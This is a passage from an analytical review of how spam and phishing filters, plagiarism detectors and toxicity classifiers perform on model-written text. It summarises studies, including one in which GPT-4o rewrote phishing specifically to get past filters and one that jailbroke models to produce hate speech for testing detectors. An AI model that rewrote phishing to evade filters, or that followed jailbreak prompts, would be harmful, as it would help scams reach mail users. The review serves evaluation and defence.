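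"Unwanted" is the hardest of these properties to judge from the text. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, asked two language models to sort 23,100 messages into phishing, spam and valid mail. The better one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of up to 0.958 for phishing but only 0.428 for spam. Given just the subject and body, it labelled 4,930 spam messages as valid. Toth and colleagues attribute this to the thin boundary between spam and valid mail, since many inboxes now file ordinary marketing under headings such as "Promotions". Whether someone wants a shop's newsletter depends mostly on that person, so a filter can't determine it from the newsletter alone.

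A detector can be very good at identifying machine-written text and still be useless as a fraud filter. Gutierrez and colleagues trained one to separate machine-written phishing from human-written phishing, and it reached an F1 of about 0.96. They included no legitimate mail, so that score doesn't measure how well the detector would catch scams or let legitimate mail through.

Authorship detectors are useful for measuring how much real spam is written by models. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious messages that Barracuda had detected. Estimating the true share of model-written messages from the share flagged requires correcting for both false positives and missed detections. Nobody could label the messages by author with certainty, so the researchers calibrated the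 detectors partly on mail sent before ChatGPT's release, when almost any flag would have been a mistake. They conservatively estimated that models had written at least 51 per cent of the spam as of April 2025. The figure was at least 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which the sender typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of model-written phishing, cite an industry report's figure of 82.6 per cent for phishing messages, but that report counted any message with "signs of AI use", which seems a looser standard.

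Barracuda's filters had detected every message in the sample, so they clearly catch a lot of machine-written spam, but the sample can't show what share they miss.

### A new author for the phishing

Measuring the two error rates separately helps distinguish the effects of changes in phishing from those of changes in ordinary mail. If the filter and its threshold stay fixed, a change in who or what writes the phishing can affect only sensitivity, and a change in ordinary mail can affect only the false positive rate.

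Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, tested the two changes in separate experiments. They used DataPhish 2025, which has four versions of each of 3,075 original messages, one written by a person and three rewritten by language models. They kept all versions of a message together in either the training set or the test set. Under an earlier random split, 96 per cent of the test messages had another version in the training set, so a filter could score well by recognising near-copies.

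To test the change of author, they trained filters on human-written mail and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of legitimate messages. They then tested the filters on phishing that models had rewritten and, as a control, on human-written phishing. In both tests, the legitimate mail came from the same distribution as before.

| Filter | Sensitivity, human-written phishing | Sensitivity, model-written phishing |
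|---|---|---|
| Word weights, trained on both classes | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Embedding weights, trained on both classes | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Nearest neighbours among both classes | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Word matching with known phishing only | 44.0% | 27.2% |
| CyberCane: embedding match with known phishing | 87.6% | 87.7% |

All three filters trained on both phishing and legitimate mail kept their sensitivity. CyberCane, the system Hakim and colleagues propose, also kept its sensitivity. It compares a message's embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, with the embeddings of known phishing messages. No filter flagged more than 1.2 per cent of legitimate mail.

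The rule that matched words against known phishing lost over a third of its already poor sensitivity. Rewriting keeps a message's purpose but removes much of the word overlap the rule depends on. A filter trained on both phishing and legitimate messages has probably learned broader differences between them, so words such as "account" and "verify" still count against a message after someone rephrases the sentences around them.

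### Phishing rewritten to get past filters

An older experiment seems to contradict this result. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rephrase phishing messages and then tested commercial and classical filters on the originals and the new versions. These are the sensitivities they published for a set of 600 phishing and 600 legitimate messages:

| Filter | Original | Rephrased, simple prompt | Rephrased, prompt with examples |
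|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.1% | 93.3% | 83.0% |
| Proofpoint | 98.6% | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 91.3% | 81.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.4% | 87.2% | 75.4% |

The counts behind these percentages don't fit 600 phishing messages unless the paper has swapped its labels for the two classes. If it has, the losses are somewhat larger, with Gmail's filter catching 589 of the originals but only 483 (80.5 per cent) of the versions from the prompt with examples, and naive Bayes catching 69.7 per cent of those versions. On a second set of longer financial scams, the published sensitivity of Gmail's filter fell from 99.0 to about 88 per cent with either prompt.

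The type of filter doesn't explain the disagreement with CyberCane, because both teams tested logistic regression on weighted word counts (the "word weights" filter in the CyberCane table). Each team also trained it on mail from the same collections as its test messages. The filter's sensitivity rose slightly in Hakim and colleagues' experiment, but in Afane and colleagues' experiment it fell from 94.7 per cent to 86.7 per cent with the simple prompt and to 79.8 per cent with examples.

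The most likely explanation for the difference seems to be the purpose of the rewriting. DataPhish contains paraphrases, whereas Afane and colleagues told GPT-4o to write messages that would get past phishing detectors, and the prompt with examples succeeded more often on their first set. Their result is evidence about attackers who use a model to evade filters, while the CyberCane result is evidence about model-written mail without that aim. A filter's owner needs both figures because some real attackers will try to evade the filter and many may only want better English. Afane and colleagues also found that adding model-written phishing to the training data improved three classical filters by 10 to 13 percentage points on rephrased mail.

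Mail filters also use evidence outside the text, such as headers, the technical lines that record how a message travelled. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. SpamAssassin missed only 9.4 per cent of the reworded messages with nearly all the original headers, but 73.7 per cent with minimal headers. The second figure comes from just 137 messages, because SpamAssassin had already missed 91 per cent of the spam with minimal headers before any rewording, compared with 38 per cent with full headers. Josten and Weis also point out that the spam was about 20 years old.

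The models in both 2024 experiments are long out of date, but newer ones also cause problems for detectors. Chen and colleagues ran ten published detectors, without retraining, on human-written mail and on mail from a range of models, including GPT-5.4. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error and is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. Nine of the ten did worse on the model-written sets. SecureNet, the best detector on human mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Its score also varied with the generator, from 0.19 on Claude's messages to 0.64 on Llama's, although the same procedure had produced both. The legitimate mail differed between the sets as well as the phishing, so missed phishing may explain only part of the fall.

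### A new stream of ordinary mail

In the other CyberCane experiment, Hakim and colleagues trained the filters on older public collections, whose ordinary mail dated from about 2002. They again set the thresholds to flag 1 per cent of ordinary mail, and ran the filters on DataPhish. The three filters trained on both classes flagged between 20.2 and 22.9 per cent of its ordinary messages. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it had planned for. Even with a threshold above the score of every ordinary message in the calibration set, the best of the three flagged 8.9 per cent of DataPhish's ordinary messages.

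Machine authorship may have contributed to these false alarms, because three quarters of DataPhish's ordinary mail is also model-rewritten, but it can't be the whole explanation. Hakim and colleagues also kept the phishing fixed and swapped the ordinary mail among three collections that all predate modern language models. The better of two trained filters flagged over 55 per cent of ordinary messages in each of the other collections when its ordinary training mail came from a single academic mailing list, but 0.3 per cent or less when that mail came from CEAS, a broad collection from 2008. The variety of the ordinary training mail evidently matters a great deal.

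A filter trained on both phishing and ordinary mail learns which words suggest ordinary mail as well as which suggest phishing. In the naive Bayes example, "Tuesday" lowered the score because it was common in that user's ordinary mail. Somebody else's ordinary mail may contain few of the words that lower the score, so it scores closer to phishing. Much the same problem appeared long before chatbots, when *Spam filter analysis* (2004) reported that Bayesian filters did drastically worse on an internet provider's whole mail stream than on one user's mail.

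All three filters in the DataPhish test still ranked the new mail well, scoring a randomly chosen phishing message above a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 97.7 per cent of the time. The old thresholds were wrong for the new scores. Gutierrez and colleagues found the same pattern in their authorship detectors. When the generator changed, F1 fell by 28 percentage points at the old threshold, but the ranking stayed good, and resetting the threshold on a labelled sample cut the gap to 4 points. Hate-speech detectors are also sensitive to the choice of threshold.

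Resetting the threshold also reduces the share of phishing caught. At the misplaced thresholds, the three filters caught 98 to 100 per cent of the phishing in DataPhish, partly because they flagged so much of the dataset. With thresholds chosen on DataPhish to give a false positive rate of 1 per cent, they caught only 66 to 74 per cent. Filters both trained and calibrated on DataPhish caught 86 to 94 per cent at a similar false positive rate. A new threshold therefore controls false alarms, but recovering the lost sensitivity seems to require training on the new stream.

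An owner who has no labelled mail from the new stream has other options. CyberCane needs only ordinary mail to set its threshold. Under the same change, it caught 86.4 per cent of phishing and flagged 5.4 per cent of ordinary messages. This false-alarm rate was more than five times the planned rate, and it rose to 26.9 per cent when the calibration mail came from the academic list. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that read each message and gave a probability of phishing, did better, catching 83.7 per cent of phishing and flagging 0.2 per cent of ordinary mail at a fixed cut-off. It took 4.6 seconds per message, while CyberCane took 0.2 seconds on a local machine. An organisation that can't run the model itself would also have to send its mail to an outside service.

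### The same error rates at a different base rate

Even if both error rates carry over perfectly, the meaning of a flag can change. Write s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Take a filter with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and give it 10,000 messages.

| | 20% of mail is bad | 0.1% of mail is bad |
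|---|---|---|
| Bad messages | 2,000 | 10 |
| Bad messages flagged | 1,800 | 9 |
| Good messages flagged | 80 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 8% |

When a fifth of the mail in an inbox is bad, nearly every flag is correct, but when only one message in a thousand is bad, 11 flags in 12 are wrong. Most published tests use sets with far more bad mail than many real streams, so their precision figures don't show how reliable flags will be in those streams. Half of the messages in Afane and colleagues' sets, for example, were phishing.

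Suppose the company from the first section runs this inbox filter on the output of its AI writing assistant. Users request 100,000 drafts a day, and 100 of them are scams. The filter flags 90 scams and 999 honest drafts. If staff read every flagged draft before anyone acts on it, reading 1,089 drafts to find 90 scams may be reasonable. If the software refuses flagged drafts automatically, it turns away about 11 honest users for every scam it stops.

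That calculation assumes the honest drafts resemble the ordinary mail on which the company set its threshold. If they differ as much as DataPhish differed from the older collections, and the false positive rate rises to 20 per cent, the filter flags about 20,000 honest drafts a day and only one flag in 223 is correct. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect some rise. They scored messages for combinations of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or to liking. Model-written phishing scored higher than human-written phishing, but for most combinations the increase from human to model writing was even larger in harmless mail. A polite, warm, persuasive tone is therefore weaker evidence of fraud when a model wrote the message.

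An AI-written draft also has no delivery headers or sending server for a mail filter to check, so a filter like SpamAssassin has to rely on the text, much as it did when it missed 91 per cent of the spam with minimal headers. The category "unwanted" means little here, because somebody has just asked for the draft. That leaves fraud, which the text alone may not reveal. A notice asking customers to confirm their details could be honest or fraudulent, depending on whether a bank's employee or an impostor requested it.

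The assistant's provider has an advantage over a mailbox owner because it can see the prompts, but a filter trained only on finished mail doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues describe detectors that screen prompts for signs of phishing before the model writes anything, and others that look for malicious intent building up over several turns of a conversation.

For half of the flags in this example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. A filter that met this target would flag about one honest draft in 1,100, so the company would need people to read and label several thousand drafts to measure the rate with any confidence.

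## Plagiarism detectors: copying, memorisation and machine authorship

A plagiarism detector finds copying by comparing a text with earlier documents. Its users assume that copied text comes from a particular source, that the detector holds this source, and that enough of the wording has survived to match. These assumptions are reasonable for a student who pastes paragraphs from a website. Any of them can fail for a chatbot, which can reword a source, reproduce one that the detector lacks, or compose an essay that has no particular source.

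### How text matching works

A text-matching program first removes differences in punctuation, spacing and capitals. It then breaks every document in its reference collection into overlapping sequences of a few words, called n-grams, and builds an index of where each one occurs. To check a new document, the program looks up the document's n-grams in the index, which is much faster than comparing the document with every stored text. It joins neighbouring matches into passages and reports how much of the document they cover.

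Suppose the collection contains the sentence "The river floods the lower fields every spring because snow in the hills melts quickly". Its 15 words make 12 overlapping four-word sequences, starting with "the river floods the" and "river floods the lower". Two students use the sentence without crediting the source.

| What the student wrote | Four-word sequences | Found in the source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
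| "The river floods the lower fields every April because snow in the hills melts quickly." | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| "Every year the thaw in the hills comes fast, and the swollen river covers the low farmland." | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Replacing "spring" with "April" breaks the four sequences that contained it. The other eight still cover 14 of the 15 words, so a program that counts words would report 93 per cent. The Jaccard coefficient divides the shared sequences by all the distinct sequences in the two texts, which gives 8/16, or 50 per cent. *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2024) lists this coefficient among the most commonly used measures of similarity. A teacher can't compare percentages from two products without knowing how each product calculates them. The paraphrase scores zero on all three measures.

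With three-word sequences, the program would find "in the hills" in the paraphrase, but also in many honest essays. In *At a Loss for Words*, Parihar (2026) describes this problem from her experience as a student and teaching assistant. Her university uses Turnitin, which compares each submission with books, journals, web pages and earlier student papers. The company claims to hold over 900 million of these student papers. An honest paper can get a high match percentage if it uses common phrases, so somebody has to read the highlighted passages before drawing any conclusion.

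### One percentage, three questions

People use the percentage to judge whether a text matches a source, whether a model has reproduced its training data, and whether a machine wrote the text. These made-up cases show that the three answers can differ.

| Case | Similarity score | Copied from a source? | Reproduced from training data? | Machine-written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student pastes in a web page | High | Yes | No | No |
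| A student gives a chatbot the page to reword | Low | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot recites a page it was trained on | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot recites a report missing from the index | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot composes a new essay | Low | No | No | Yes |
| A student composes a new essay | Low | No | No | No |

A low score shows only that the index holds no document with much the same wording. It does not rule out any answer to the questions in the other columns.

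Vendors often sell a separate AI-writing detector in the same product as the plagiarism checker. It works from features of the text itself, such as how predictable the wording is, and doesn't search a collection of sources. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view* says that the company's AI-writing percentage is independent of its similarity score. The guide also warns that the detector may misidentify human writing, and that nobody should act against a student based on its result alone.

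Some universities in China now screen theses with such detectors. In Guangming Online's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026), four scholars argue that the resulting "AI rate" should not be decisive. Results can differ between platforms, and even when the same paper is submitted twice to the same platform. This inconsistency would make a single result unreliable even if the detector were right on average.

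### Copies that a model has reworded

In *PlagBench*, Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of similarity checkers on model-written copies. They had three models, all now obsolete, write paraphrases, summaries and unplagiarised texts from human-written scientific abstracts, short stories and technology news, which made 46,500 pairs. The unplagiarised texts shared a topic and opening with the original but were meant to differ in detail. The team tested the detectors on 810 pairs, which included some verbatim copies and were half free of plagiarism.

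The results below pool the published figures for the three models.

| Detector | Verbatim copies caught | Paraphrases caught | Summaries caught | Unplagiarised texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero's plagiarism checker | 37% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Prepostseo | 52% | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Lee and colleagues' 2023 detector | 82% | 84% | 85% | 20% |

Two commercial checkers missed about half or more of the verbatim copies. One explanation Lee and colleagues offer is that the checkers failed to find the originals on the internet. Their own detector received both texts and didn't have to search, so the comparison is hardly fair to the commercial products. Still, the result illustrates that even an exact copy can score zero when the checker has no access to the source.

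GPT-4 Turbo, which also received both texts, separated plagiarised from unplagiarised pairs almost perfectly when the prompt included worked examples. When asked to name the type of plagiarism, it correctly labelled nearly all verbatim copies and most paraphrases, but only about one in six summaries. It labelled most of the other summaries as paraphrases.

Later tests come from PAN, a long-running series of competitions in which teams run their detectors on shared data. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, paired scientific papers on similar subjects. In most pairs, a language model had paraphrased paragraphs from one paper and put them into the other. A word-sequence matcher from 2012 found 8 per cent of the reused text, compared with 35 per cent on the older PAN data. The best of the newer systems, Linq, compares embeddings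 of paragraphs, so it can match meaning without shared wording. It found 82 per cent, although only 58 per cent of the text it flagged was reused. On the older data it found 45 per cent, so it isn't a better detector for every kind of copying.

About a quarter of the pairs of papers contained no plagiarism, but a model had paraphrased some of a paper's own paragraphs. The organisers included these pairs because researchers may legitimately use a model to edit their work, and a detector that flags such editing produces false accusations. One embedding method, built on Llama, flagged these paragraphs about twice as often as the copied ones. The organisers suspect that it was detecting shared subjects rather than copying, since they had paired papers on similar subjects.

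In the next competition, detectors also had to find the sources. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four models merge two to four papers into a new one, and asked teams to find the originals among 100,000 papers. BM25, an old search method, did surprisingly well. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight and ignores word order.

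| Search method | Sources in the top 10 | Sources in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58% | 78% |
| Linq embeddings | 45% | 73% |
| Winning team: both kinds of search, sentence by sentence | 85% | 96% |

The organisers' explanation is that technical terms in physics and computer science often survive heavy paraphrasing. If so, the 2012 matcher probably failed because it needed unbroken sequences, which paraphrasing breaks up long before it removes the specialist vocabulary. So word matching still works on model-written papers, at least for producing a list of documents to check.

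A search can't decide by itself whether anyone plagiarised, because it returns a top ten for an honest paper too. Every paper in the 2026 test was a synthetic plagiarism, so the test couldn't measure a false positive rate. The organisers had also kept only papers with recoverable traces of their sources. In a second set without that selection, the first correct source BM25 found tended to appear lower in the list, and the organisers were unsure whether some of the papers retained enough source material to count as plagiarism.

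### Copied ideas

A text can copy an idea without copying its distinctive vocabulary. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for similarities between existing work and 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24 per cent) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from earlier work. In controlled experiments, automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching copied ideas of this kind.

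Earlier studies asked experts to rate the novelty and feasibility of such proposals, and reported that models could produce novel research ideas. But a reviewer who doesn't know the source can honestly call a copied proposal novel, particularly if it uses new terms for each step. Novelty ratings therefore partly measure what reviewers happen to know. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked their experts to search for the source, though 24 per cent may be too low if the experts missed some sources.

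The makers of one automated research system have replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that many uncited overlaps are omissions that human authors commonly make too. They may be right, but testing this would require experts to search just as hard for the sources of human proposals.

One reason for the overlap may be that a model given many papers tends to rely on very few of them. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) analysed ideas that ten models generated on 15 machine-learning topics. It estimated how much each supplied paper influenced four parts of an idea, such as its motivation and its approach. In 79.3 per cent of the ideas, only one or two papers had the highest scores across all four parts. Relying mainly on one paper isn't plagiarism if the author credits it, but it comes close if they don't.

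People can also use models to disguise copying. Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* quotes a *Nature* report on researchers who identified more than 400 copycat papers in 112 journals. The researchers also showed that AI-generated biomedical studies could get past publishers' plagiarism checks.

### Text from the training data

Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which language models reproduced parts of their training data, sometimes word for word and sometimes paraphrased or expanded. A similarity checker can detect this only where its collection overlaps with the training data, which many developers keep secret.

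A match doesn't prove memorisation either. The user may have pasted the source into the prompt, or the model may have found it through a web search. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know whether the document was in the training data and what was in the model's context when it wrote the passage. A developer can look up both, but a teacher, journal editor or user usually can't. As *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out, a user has no reliable way to tell whether a passage is a synthesis, a paraphrase of one source or a combination of a few.

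### Who is the plagiarist?

*Plagiarism in the age of AI* (Paulson, 2026) defines plagiarism in the usual way, as using another person's work without acknowledgement and passing it off as your own. Blame also depends on whether the author could have known the source. Someone who independently arrives at an old result hasn't plagiarised it, though they may have been careless about reading.

Reuse and missing credit are features of a text, so they can occur in a model's output as well as a person's. Passing the work off as one's own requires someone to submit it under their name. If the source is in the prompt or search results, the system can identify and cite it, so a missing citation is a defect the developer can fix. When the model draws on its training, however, it may have no usable record of which document an idea came from.

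The person who submits the text may or may not know that it has a source. A student who asks a chatbot to disguise a particular article knows the source, but a researcher who asks for a fresh proposal may have no idea that one exists.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* calls the second situation "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution that comes from how models generate text rather than from anyone's intent. A commentary by researchers at Northwestern and the US National Institutes of Health, which Northwestern University (2026) summarises, puts the responsibility on the researchers who use the tools. The two views are compatible, because researchers can be responsible for correcting misattribution that nobody intended. But the duty to check has to allow for how hard checking is. Thirteen experts had to be told to hunt for sources before they found them, so a researcher who searches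 properly and misses one has done something less serious than one who never looks.

Researchers also disagree about whether a text with no identifiable source can be plagiarism. Pudasaini and colleagues use "AI-generated plagiarism" for any claim that a model's text is one's own work. The PAN organisers reserve plagiarism for uncredited reuse of other people's ideas and text. The PAN definition seems better for judging similarity checkers, because they look for reuse and cannot detect an essay that copies nothing but wasn't written by the student. Submitting such an essay can still be misconduct. Paulson recalls a student who pasted paragraphs from the papers he was supposed to review, and objects partly because the student had learned nothing from them. The same objection applies to a student who submits a chatbot's entirely new essay, even though no earlier author has lost any credit.

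### Comparing a text with what models produce

One proposal for such cases keeps the text matcher but replaces the reference collection. Sharma and Sodhi (2023), in *Calculating Originality of LLM Assisted Source Code*, would compare a student's program with code that language models produce for the same task. If D is the program and O is the part that the student contributed, the originality score is

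o(D) = |O| / |D|.

Nobody knows what the student typed into the chatbot, so a neural network generates a set of candidate prompts and a language model answers them. An ordinary matcher then removes everything in the student's program that appears in the answers, and the score is the fraction of the program that remains. For example, if 150 lines of a 200-line program match the answers, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The network then adjusts the prompts to make the remainder as small as possible.

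The guesses need a limit on their number and length. Without one, a prompt could contain the whole program and ask the model to repeat it, which would give any program a score of zero. The score therefore depends on the limit and the model chosen, so the release of a new chatbot could change a student's mark.

Sharma and Sodhi tried the idea with only 64 possible prompts, ten answers to each, and 50 test programs that people had scored by hand. The network's mean squared error was 0.3, which is worse than if it had given every program a score of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that constant guess can't produce an error above 0.25. The result therefore doesn't justify their calling it encouraging, though this was a small pilot with early models, and a larger system might do much better.

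A larger system would still measure only whether a model could have written the program, which doesn't show that one did. Many beginners' exercises have a standard solution, so a student who writes insertion sort correctly without help will produce something close to the chatbot's version and get a low originality score. The method makes more sense for long, open-ended assignments, where two people working separately would rarely write the same thing.

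Paulson's department at Cambridge checks programming assignments more directly, by inviting students to a brief interview about the code they submitted, on the principle that those who didn't write it won't know anything about it. A student who had carefully studied a chatbot's program might pass, but would at least have learned how it worked.

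## Toxicity and hate-speech classifiers: does the construct carry over?

A toxicity classifier is designed to predict how people would react to a text. People may react differently to the same words when a chatbot writes them, so a classifier that is accurate on human-written text could still be wrong about a model's reply. Toxicity is therefore a good case for testing whether a construct keeps its meaning when a model writes the text.

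### From comment sections to language models

Many news sites closed their comment sections because finding the abusive comments among millions took too much money and labour. Google's *When computers learn to swear* announced Perspective API as a remedy. A publisher's software sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1, which can help moderators decide what to read first or be used to warn commenters before they post. Jigsaw did not intend the scores to replace moderators, and Rauh and colleagues point out that its documentation lists automated moderation as a "use to avoid".

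The service was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. VentureBeat reported its scale in *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Researchers with more text than they could read also adopted it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers and sorted them by how each used the service.

| What the researchers did with Perspective | Papers |
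|---|---|
| Tested it as a detector, usually as a baseline | 83 |
| Graded or probed language models | 61 |
| Measured online discussion | 50 |
| Filtered training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticised it | 18 |

Perspective's use for grading models owes much to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt. Each language model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective scored them all for toxicity. One of the two summary measures was the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, that share was 87 per cent when the prompt was itself toxic and 50 per cent when it wasn't.

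Taking the worst of 25 continuations magnifies the effect of the classifier's false positives. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, and Perspective wrongly flags 2 per cent of its continuations at random. The chance of at least one flag in 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent, so this model would look nearly as bad as GPT-3 did on non-toxic prompts. With five continuations per prompt, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Real false positives probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower both numbers, but the effect can still be large.

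Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective on model text. Three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88 per cent of the web documents and 80 per cent of the GPT-2 passages, and the correlations with its scores were 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. In samples this small, the gap in agreement could be chance, but the fall in correlation is less likely to be. Part of that fall may be because the GPT-2 passages were short fragments, which people also find hard to judge.

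*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also used Perspective in its benchmark suite, HELM, but acknowledges that the evidence for the validity and reliability of its measures is uneven. *Aya Model* (2024) later used the API to grade a multilingual model. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) used it to measure whether a repaired model had become less toxic, but warns that the score comes from a single model and may not match human perception.

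Researchers often couldn't compare toxicity results, even when they used the same API and the same prompts. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), HELM generated 5 continuations per prompt, while RealToxicityPrompts generated 25. HELM also used Perspective's score for the first section of each text, while RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole text. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing it, which made results even harder to compare.

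### A definition about leaving a discussion

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and "likely to make someone leave a discussion" (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). This definition makes sense for a comment section, where an insult can drive other readers away.

A chatbot's reply to one user has no such audience. If the user closes the window, nobody else's discussion suffers, and the user may have left because the answer was complete. One could stretch the definition to cover any reply that would put off a reasonable user, but then a blunt, correct answer about a bad business plan might count as toxic, while a friendly reply with dangerous medical advice would not. Using toxicity as a proxy for safety would miss the dangerous advice, which is an example of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

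The claim that rude comments make readers leave is also doubtful for comments written by humans. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. In other studies, toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees. Toxic posts evidently repel some readers and engage others, so the effect depends on the reader as well as the text. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment, young adults, and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

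Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) describe several ways model outputs differ from human comments. Perspective scores a text without its context. In their example, "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed," the second sentence sounds like a threat on its own. Human comments also lose their context when Perspective scores them, but a chatbot's reply may depend on pages of earlier conversation. Length also matters. If Perspective gives too much weight to a single word, it could rate a long, harmless passage as toxic because of one sentence.

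They also argue that different norms apply to the speaker. A moderation tool has to balance protecting readers against the commenter's freedom to speak, but a language model has no such freedom to protect, which would justify a stricter standard for models. A looser standard seems right when the user has asked for the offensive text, such as a novelist who wants a cruel line for a villain or a developer who needs toxic examples to train a new classifier.

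The people at risk can also differ. Jigsaw's definition is about harm to readers, but most of the benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues examined measure harm to the people a text describes. A classifier built on Jigsaw's definition could therefore miss a demeaning stereotype that a chatbot calmly repeats to a user who doesn't object to it. Classifiers can also make the opposite error and flag text that quotes or refers to hate speech to denounce it. VentureBeat describes a study in which Perspective correctly classified fewer than one in five such texts. A chatbot writes this kind of text when a user asks why a phrase is offensive.

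The construct still carries over in some cases. A threat or a racist insult is unacceptable from a commenter and, in nearly every setting, from a chatbot. We need labelled model text to measure how often the differences between the two change the right label.

### Reading a score as a probability

Gehman and colleagues wrote that "we can meaningfully interpret the score as a probability of toxicity". Their reason was that Jigsaw had calibrated the Perspective API with isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising curve from a classifier's raw outputs to the share of texts that people labelled toxic. Similarly, according to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic.

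But Jigsaw fitted the curve to the half-toxic data set that Hartmann and colleagues describe, so the 2020 claim holds only for streams with the same even split. If only the base rate differs, Bayes' rule converts a score s to the probability p at a base rate b:

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)].

| Perspective score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
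| 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

If one in a hundred of a model's replies is toxic, a reply that scores exactly 0.5, the usual cut-off for grading models, has only a 1 per cent chance of being toxic. Coral, a commenting tool for news sites, set its default threshold at 0.8. Moderators there had a practical reason to avoid false alarms, because each one held up a reader's comment. False alarms don't cause such delays when researchers grade models, but they still make the model look worse than it is.

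Even a correctly adjusted score does not specify which readers would object. If 8 in 10 people would object to a comment, a publisher who shows it to thousands can expect many complaints, but a private reply has only one reader, who may be one of the 2 in 10 who would not object. The documentation's figure also describes a general population of readers, and Kumar and colleagues' survey suggests that the people most exposed to abuse would object more often than that population does.

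### Hate speech written on request

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of such classifiers on model text. It used six models, all now obsolete, and six short prompts. Three of the prompts asked for something toxic, harmful or negative about a group, and the other three asked for something good, positive or unspecified. The prompts covered 34 groups, such as Hindus, refugees and people with physical disabilities. Each model answered three times normally and three times under each of two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to switch off its safeguards.

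This produced 11,016 responses. At least two of three hate-speech researchers on the team labelled each one, and the third settled disagreements. Their agreement was good. After removing refusals, the team ran eight detectors on the remaining 7,838 samples, 3,641 of which were hateful.

The study used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which covers hateful comments about someone's identity, because it fits the study's definition of hate speech better than the general toxicity score. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the toxicity score used in RealToxicityPrompts and HELM. Hate speech is a narrower construct than toxicity, and its definition doesn't include whether a comment makes readers leave a discussion.

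These are the F1 scores for four of the detectors:

| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Shen and colleagues take the overall scores as support for using these detectors on model text. They see the drop in scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a sign that detectors probably cannot identify hate speech from more capable models, but their own numbers are evidence of a different problem.

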